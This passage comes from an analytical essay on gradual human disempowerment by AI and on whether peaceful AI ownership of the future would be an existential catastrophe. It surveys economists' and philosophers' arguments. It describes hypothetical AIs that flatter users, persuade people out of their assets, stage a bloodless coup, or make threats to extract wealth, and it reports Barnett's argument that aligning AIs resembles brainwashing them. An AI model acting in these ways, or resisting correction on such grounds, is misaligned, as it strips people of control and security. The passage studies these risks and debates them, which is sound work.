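Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state cannot be relied on to correct one another. If wages collapsed, the state could redistribute income, but citizens who live on state payments have lost their economic influence over the state, while the state has gained influence over them. Voters could demand more direct power, but that would make the state more vulnerable to whatever AI-made culture led them to want. If the state regulated culture instead, it would gain power over what voters believe. AI companies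 could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose ways to measure such losses of power. They look at decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree, and especially at the smallest ones. If a committee of five decides by majority, any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten smallest coalitions. If an AI takes one seat, only four of the ten are still entirely human. If AIs take two seats, only one is left, and if they take three, there are none. Most of the all-human coalitions disappear when AI takes the first seat, even though humans still hold four of the five.

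Humans can also lose power while keeping their seats on a committee, if an AI decides which options the committee considers. In the model's end state, a single smallest coalition decides everything. The same is true of a committee that requires unanimity, where that coalition includes every member, so the number of coalitions means little unless we also know who belongs to them. Such measures could help people notice that they were losing power, but not estimate how likely they were to lose it permanently.

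### Would everyone lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that human wages will disappear but doubts that all humans will lose power. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent. Competition doesn't force people to give AIs property, because an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

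Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power if honest, superintelligent advisers were warning them about it. They would have strong reasons to coordinate, and their small number would make coordination easier. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AIs is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

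This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would be disempowered, but it offers most people little security. Someone living on a small pension has as much to fear from a few dozen rulers with AI armies as from the AIs themselves. People can also keep formal authority after they have lost real power. For example, Britain's tax office still collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends the money.

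Davidson finds gradual disempowerment more plausible if AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. In his scenario, about twenty AI companies compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt those companies' models for customers. People prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they come to think it is fine for AIs to spend resources on their own goals. A shrinking minority of careful investors keeps some control. Davidson doubts that AIs would stay only somewhat misaligned for long, because millions of them would be working on AI alignment.

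In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. They may act on the mere expectation of a change, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. Some American states, for example, have already banned AI personhood. Resistance would have to come early, though, because strikes stop working once employers don't need workers, and revolts may stop working once the police are machines. Jedlička also expects serious social conflict, so even if resistance succeeded, the transition might not be peaceful.

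### States that live on oil

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and has little need of its citizens' taxes. In Equatorial Guinea, for example, oil made the country one of Africa's richest per person, but many of its people are still poor, and the same president has ruled since 1979. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, fear that governments living on AI revenue would similarly lose their incentive to look after people. They want governments to tax the use of AI models before that happens.

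Researchers disagree about how typical such cases are. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian.

Some oil states treat their citizens very well. Norway saves its oil revenue in a fund worth roughly $2 trillion. But it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and its government still needs taxes from workers. Kuwait is a closer parallel to an economy that AIs own. It doesn't tax its citizens' wages, gives most working citizens government jobs, and provides free schooling and health care. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies.

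Kuwaitis live comfortably, but they are less secure. The emir suspended parliament in 2024, and the government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, which most state benefits depend on. Gulf rulers also still have reason to fear their people. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending, much of it on housing and jobs. A government with AI soldiers might not feel the need to placate its people this way.

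Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the next year the state's Supreme Court ruled that the payment depends on a new budget decision every year. Alaskans still received a smaller dividend and could vote for politicians who promised a bigger one. Oil states therefore suggest that governments can spend decades looking after people they don't need, particularly if strong institutions came before the money, although many of those people depend on a decision their government can change.

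### Losing security without theft

People could also lose their security even if everyone respected their legal titles to property. Suppose human income grows by 5 per cent a year, while the cost of basic food, housing and energy starts at a tenth of that income and grows by 10 per cent a year because AIs keep bidding up the price of land and power.

| Year | Human income | Cost of subsistence | Left over |
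|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 265 | 67 | 198 |
| 35 | 552 | 281 | 271 |
| 45 | 899 | 729 | 170 |
| 50 | 1,147 | 1,174 | −27 |

The cost of subsistence overtakes income after about 50 years. The money left over triples in the first 35 years and is gone 15 years later, so people would feel richer for most of the time before they became destitute. If subsistence initially cost only a hundredth of income, it would not overtake income until about year 99.

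Better technology could prevent this, for example by growing food on much less land. People who owned farmland or power stations would also be safe, because their income would rise with prices. Owning a home may not help as much. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, because most of a house's value comes from the building or from having other people nearby.

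Legislators could also rewrite taxes and laws to suit the AIs that own the economy. If a land tax equaled the rent the highest bidder would pay, a family whose flat could hold several hundred server racks might owe far more than it earns, even though the tax applied equally to humans and AIs. Laws might become so complex that nobody could challenge a tax bill without an AI's help.

AIs could also persuade or cheat people out of their assets one at a time. If people lose 2 per cent of what they still own each year through bad investments, addictive products and poor advice, they have about 13 per cent left after a century. Each loss would look like a private mistake. Deliberate lies would be fraud, but AIs may be able to persuade people without lying, by telling them what they want to hear. Putting assets in trusts that pay an income but can't be sold would protect people from some of this,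 if the trustees were reliable.

### Forecasts that assume secure property

Zvi criticises economists for assuming that property rights will survive. He says Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality depends on several unstated conditions: humans must survive, invest sensibly even though AIs are far cleverer, and remain the main owners of capital, while everyone respects private property indefinitely and at any scale. He finds the assumption about property especially odd in an essay that recommends heavy wealth taxes, which he regards as the nice way of not respecting property. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

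Patel has clarified that the essay took no position on whether property rights would hold. It was meant to explore what follows if Piketty's model of inequality describes an automated economy. Economists can reasonably ask this, but an answer that assumes property rights will hold is no evidence that they will. Zvi's list has a similar limit, because pointing out that an assumption is unproven doesn't show that it is false.

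### A tiny share of a vast economy

Optimists answer that humans could live well on a share of output too small to matter much to AIs. Giving eight billion people $10,000 a year each would take about two-thirds of the world's present output, but less than 0.1 per cent of the output of an economy a thousand times larger. Zvi agrees that a very small tax could make everyone rich, provided humans could still enforce it.

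Many people would depend on that tax from the start. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets, and 42 per cent own no shares. AIs would have little reason to stop paying a small bill, but its size wouldn't give them a reason to continue. India stopped paying its princes even though it could easily have afforded to keep going.

Barnett argues that people today can leave later problems to more capable successors. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment would be slow enough for people to study it as it happened and use AI to respond. These arguments are persuasive for problems the successors would want to solve, such as producing food on less land, but not if the successors no longer want to support humans. People would have to deal with that danger before handing over control, while they could still choose what their successors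 would care about.

### Safeguards that would break the argument

Many proposed safeguards would make people richer without making any premise of the postponement argument false. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a lasting fall in inequality requires policies that spread the income from capital, including computers and robots. Their options include giving everyone some capital, or taxing capital to fund a basic income. Either would help the quarter of Americans with no wealth, but someone would still have to enforce people's ownership of the capital or collect the taxes.

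Another approach is to keep humans necessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could activate or lease. Citizens could then withhold computing power as workers can now withhold labour. The keys would have to cover new chips as well as old ones. If only the original chips had keys and total computing power doubled every year, the share citizens controlled would fall from 100 per cent to about 0.1 per cent in ten years.

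Governments could also require humans to take part in important decisions. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, and want organisations to keep enough human expertise to take decisions back from AIs. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI influence would mostly delay the problem, because countries that accepted them would fall behind countries that didn't.

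AIs could instead become reliable enforcers of human claims. AI soldiers and judges might refuse to take people's property even if a government ordered them to, as human soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. People would then be secure even if the economy didn't need them. But this would last only if the AIs' successors also refused and no ruler or company had the power to retrain them all. The AIs would also have to protect more than legal titles, because people could keep their property and still be unable to afford necessities if prices rose. A guaranteed quantity of food, energy and living space would protect them from this better than a guaranteed sum of money.

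## Whether peaceful AI dominance would be an existential catastrophe

In one hypothetical future, AIs permanently own nearly everything on Earth and beyond, but every safeguard for humans holds. Nobody goes hungry, no government or AI ever revokes a human claim, and people live better than anyone does today. The postponement argument doesn't apply to this future because humans stay secure. Some philosophers would still call it an existential catastrophe, while others would call it a success.

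### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy most of its potential for a good future permanently. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares this with a shorter definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". By either definition, an existential catastrophe can happen even if everyone survives. Bostrom calls one kind "flawed realization", in which civilisation reaches the limits of technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and nobody can feasibly put this right. One of his examples is a rich future run by machines that aren't conscious, with nobody there to enjoy the wealth.

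AI ownership doesn't automatically meet these definitions. Both philosophers use "humanity" to mean roughly Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include our successors. Greaves writes that AIs could replace humans as the dominant species without catastrophe if they were intelligent and sentient. Even AIs that felt nothing might avoid a catastrophe by creating large numbers of beings with good lives.

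"Potential" is also hard to define. If it means the best future that is still possible, it hardly ever falls, because some tiny chance of recovery always remains. Greaves prefers to ask how much an event lowers the expected value of the future, which is the probability-weighted average of the values of all possible futures. The AI-owned future must then be compared with what humans would otherwise have achieved, which might not be much. In a simple model from Forethought's *Better Futures*, a future's value is the product of several independent scores for things like happiness, freedom and diversity. With five scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future achieves only about 3 per cent of the maximum. If human control would bring 3 per cent, AI ownership would lose a sixth of the expected value if it brought 2.5 per cent, and 99 per cent of it if it brought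 0.03 per cent.

### Why comfort might not be enough

The argument that even the best case of peaceful AI dominance would be a catastrophe rests on three claims: most possible value lies in the long-term future, whoever holds the resources decides how to use them, and AIs with other goals would use them for little of value. If all three are true, permanent AI ownership would lose most of the future's potential value, however well people live.

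Bostrom's figures show why the long-term future might matter so much. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ future lives of ordinary length, more than a million for each person now alive. If software minds spread across the accessible universe, he estimates there would be at least 10⁵² lives.

### A humanity that keeps one part in a billion

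*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AIs will care about humanity just enough to let it live well on a tiny share of the universe's resources, which is close to this best case. The post puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, while Forethought puts it at 20 billion, so one billionth would be between 4 and 20 galaxies. One billionth of the 10²² stars Forethought counts would be about ten trillion, or more than a thousand for each person now alive.

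How value grows with resources determines whether humans would then have almost everything that matters or almost nothing. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, bring twice the value. On a bounded view, extra resources add less and less as value approaches a ceiling. The table illustrates a bounded view with the formula *n*/(*n* + ¼), where *n* is the number of stars. Under this formula, a good society around a single star achieves 80 per cent of the maximum value, a figure Forethought also uses as an illustration. The table assigns no value to anything AIs do.

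| What humans keep | Stars | Value on the linear view | Value on the bounded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10²² | 100% | Almost 100% |
| One part in a billion | 10¹³ | 0.0000001% | Almost 100% |
| The solar system | 1 | Practically 0% | 80% |

The linear view has an implausible consequence. If value is proportional to the number of stars, a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-perfect universe and otherwise extinction is worth about 10¹⁷ times as much as a guaranteed utopia in our solar system, yet few people would choose the gamble.

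The bounded view seems closer to common sense, but Forethought doubts that it makes a near-ideal future easy to reach. The ceiling might apply to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations. Anything that starts on Earth would then add very little to the total, and over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line, so the view would be linear in practice.

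The ceiling might instead apply only to the difference that Earth's civilisation makes. Forethought thinks it is then more natural to count good and bad things separately, which makes the view very sensitive to suffering. It calculates that misery filling one star system in 10²² could bring the total below half of what was possible. Even if people lived happily around humanity's ten trillion stars, someone with this view would need to know that there was almost no suffering around the AIs' stars.

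A future can also miss out on nearly all of the possible value without being bleak. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that our world, even with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. On the linear view, a future that is wonderful to live in could therefore still count as an existential catastrophe.

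### Paying AIs to use their resources differently

Owners decide how to use their property, but other people can pay them to use it differently. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a future in which most people are content with a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Forethought expects superintelligent AIs to make such deals easier, because the AIs could draft contracts that neither side can break.

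Humans with a billionth of all resources could still buy a lot if what they wanted was cheap. Suppose AIs employ vast numbers of conscious workers, and giving them all good lives would take one ten-billionth of the AIs' resources. Humans could pay for this with a tenth of their wealth. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests that people who mainly want to reduce suffering could benefit from trading with those who have other values.

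Trade helps much less if both sides have linear values. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible makes fewer of them whenever it uses a star for something else, and a star used to make paperclips as efficiently as possible is unlikely to also be the best place for people to live. Trade would then leave humans with little more than they already owned. It therefore helps least under linear values, which also make a small human share look most disastrous.

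People who care about others are also vulnerable to threats. Someone indifferent to cruelty could threaten to mistreat animals unless an animal lover paid. Humans who cared about digital minds might lose much of their wealth to AIs making similar threats, and if they refused to pay, the AIs might carry out the threats.

### Barnett's defence of an AI future

Barnett disputes the claim that AIs would use their resources for little of value. He also thinks AIs may deserve a share of the future. In his view, an entity's right to freedom should depend on what kind of mind it has, not on whether it is biological. We let children grow up, gain legal freedoms and become powerful even if their values differ from ours, and he sees no moral reason to treat an AI with a similarly sophisticated mind differently. Barnett finds the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless"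 from an impartial point of view.

Barnett asks us to imagine people genetically engineered to serve their parents. If one of them wanted something else, even just to collect paperclips, the parents could have that person brainwashed or replaced. Most of us would be horrified, and he thinks much AI alignment research proposes something very similar for AIs. He accepts that we know far less about AIs than about children, so he would extend AIs' freedoms gradually.

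In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argues that AIs with strange goals could still have valuable lives. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so it may arise readily in complex minds. AIs also learn from human writing, so they will probably share many of our ideas about what is valuable. Even AIs that made only paperclips might enjoy making them, and Barnett doesn't think wanting a paperclip is much less worthy than wanting a luxury watch.

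Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks that comparing AIs to companies is just as accurate as comparing them to children. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* explains that Christiano also distinguishes having moral worth from being a good successor to humanity. Many people think animals deserve moral consideration, but nobody would let tigers decide what to do with the galaxy. This distinction is a good reason not to give AIs the universe, but a weaker reason to take back what they have bought.

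Barnett's case doesn't require certainty that AIs will be conscious. If the chance were 70 per cent and conscious AIs would have lives as good as ours, their expected welfare would be 70 per cent of ours, so the expected loss would be 30 per cent rather than nearly everything. How much welfare AIs would produce with their resources matters more than the probability that they are conscious.

One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expected nearly all value to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it. Two agents might both try to create good experiences but disagree about which are best, so one might create only a hundredth as much value, by the other's standards, with the same computing power. Barnett replied that an AI that makes itself intensely happy for selfish reasons creates as much value as one that makes another AI happy. The commenter thought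 selfish agents would create too few beings to produce much value, and doubted that AIs would care about their own experiences at all.

Another commenter proposed a simple model in which a million sets of values are compatible with human moral ideas. We know that some humans hold the set we favour, but AIs' values are drawn at random from the million. If AIs between them held a thousand sets, the chance that ours was among them would be one in a thousand. Barnett asked whether this would also be a reason to worry about the next generation of humans. The commenter expected values to be much more similar between human generations than between humans and AIs.

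AI ownership would be especially bad if humans who reflected carefully came to agree with one another, but AIs didn't come to agree with them. Forethought finds this less plausible than people often assume, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same detailed idea of the best future. If humans would disagree with one another, human control would also lose most of the future's potential value by almost anyone's standards. If AIs would come to agree with humans, it would matter little who was in control. But this reasoning is about reaching an almost ideal future. Humans might still agree on enough, such as the importance of avoiding suffering, to use resources much better than indifferent AIs would.

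### Present people, total welfare and self-government

For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, the best case is very good news. Barnett thinks these people would gain so much from advanced AI that delaying it would harm them considerably. But a small share of resources might eventually limit their lives too. Bostrom notes that software minds could have unlimited lifespans, but that how much life they get would depend on the resources they control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that people with little matter could never become as capable as the strongest AIs. With a thousand stars each, though, people could put off these limits for a very long time.

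Someone who cares about the total welfare of all minds has no basic reason to prefer human owners over AI owners. Barnett suggests that a large population of AIs living modestly might have more total welfare than a small population of rich humans. Forethought also warns that if people owned digital minds like any other software, those minds might live much worse lives than they could have. On this view, ownership by AIs could be better or worse than ownership by humans, depending on what the AIs are like.

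Someone who cares most about humanity's self-government would see even the best case as a serious loss, however happy people are. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. He also holds that even unused power can dominate people, which suggests why disempowerment might be bad in itself. Someone enslaved by a kind master can still object to being in the master's power, and people in the best case might object in the same way. Bales cites Robert Sparrow, who argues that we should want to avoid this kind of domination by AIs. Bales also notes that AIs could shape people's beliefs and preferences, so people might be content partly because AIs made them so.

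What humans would still govern also matters. Swiss voters have little influence over the rest of the world, but they run their own country, and nobody considers this a catastrophe. In the best case, humans could likewise govern themselves across several galaxies, though only because much stronger AIs allowed it. Someone could think this loss of self-government is a grave wrong without calling it an existential catastrophe. By Greaves's approach, it would be one only if self-government accounted for a large part of the future's value.

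### Buying the world or seizing it

In two hypothetical futures, AIs own all but a billionth of the universe, and humans live equally well in both. In the first, AIs bought their share over several centuries. In the second, they disabled every government in an afternoon without hurting anyone, then gave humans the remaining billionth. If only welfare matters, the two futures are equally good.

Nozick would disagree, because he thought the justice of a distribution depended on whether it came about through just steps. He would say that the coup wronged people but the purchases didn't. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, gives a different reason to care about means. He regards humanity's future as a vast shared project and thinks the shape of its history matters, as well as people's quality of life "considered in isolation from how it got that way". This implies that it matters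 whether humanity chooses its successors or loses to them.

The difference between conquest and a voluntary sale matters less to people born 500 years later, who never agreed to the sale and inherit the same billionth either way. A generation that sells humanity's say over the future is selling something its descendants have as much claim to, whereas people usually have no such claim to a family farm their grandparents sold. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people are not free to sell themselves into slavery, because that would defeat the purpose of letting them choose freely. His argument seems even stronger when people give up the freedom of others.

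How AIs gained dominance is also evidence of how they might treat humans afterwards. AIs that staged a coup have shown that they will overrule humans when it suits them. Centuries of honoured contracts would give humans some reason to trust AIs, though the AIs may never have had a good enough reason to break them. The best case leaves this difference out because it assumes that humans are safe for ever, but in practice the difference might be the strongest reason to prefer the purchases.

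### How long people would have to change their minds

A coup could be over before anyone understood it, whereas people could stop selling to AIs if they saw that AIs were using resources badly. The faster AIs grew rich, the less time people would have to do this. Suppose again that humans start with 95 per cent of the world's wealth and consume 3 per cent of theirs a year, while AIs reinvest everything. If both earn the same return, humans still own about 91 per cent after 20 years. If AIs' annual return is 20 percentage points higher, humans own only about 16 per cent, so a mistake that took 20 years to notice would be very hard to correct.

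Reversing a peaceful transfer could also require force. AIs would legally own everything they had bought, so humans who wanted it back might have to seize it. After a coup, people would have every right to take back power but probably couldn't.

An outcome can be an existential catastrophe even if humans have a small chance of recovering from it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1 per cent chance of falling before humans go extinct, and still counts it as an existential catastrophe. To avoid being one, peaceful outcompetition would therefore have to leave humans with a good chance of regaining control.

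Christiano prefers aligned AI partly because it keeps more options open. People who stay in control can hand the future to AIs later, but people who give up control may be unable to regain it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* says that people could probably solve alignment well enough with sufficient time and effort, but warns that building ever more capable AIs without much progress on alignment could eventually disempower humanity permanently.

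One way to keep options open would be to let AIs own property in the solar system while postponing all claims to other stars. On the linear view, almost everything of value is outside the solar system, but waiting would lose very little of it. The expansion of the universe carries roughly one galaxy out of reach every few years, so a delay of 1,000 years would lose a few hundred galaxies out of billions. Bostrom considers even several million years a brief delay. The rule would be hard to enforce because the first company, country or AI to break it might be able to claim whole galaxies before anyone could stop it.
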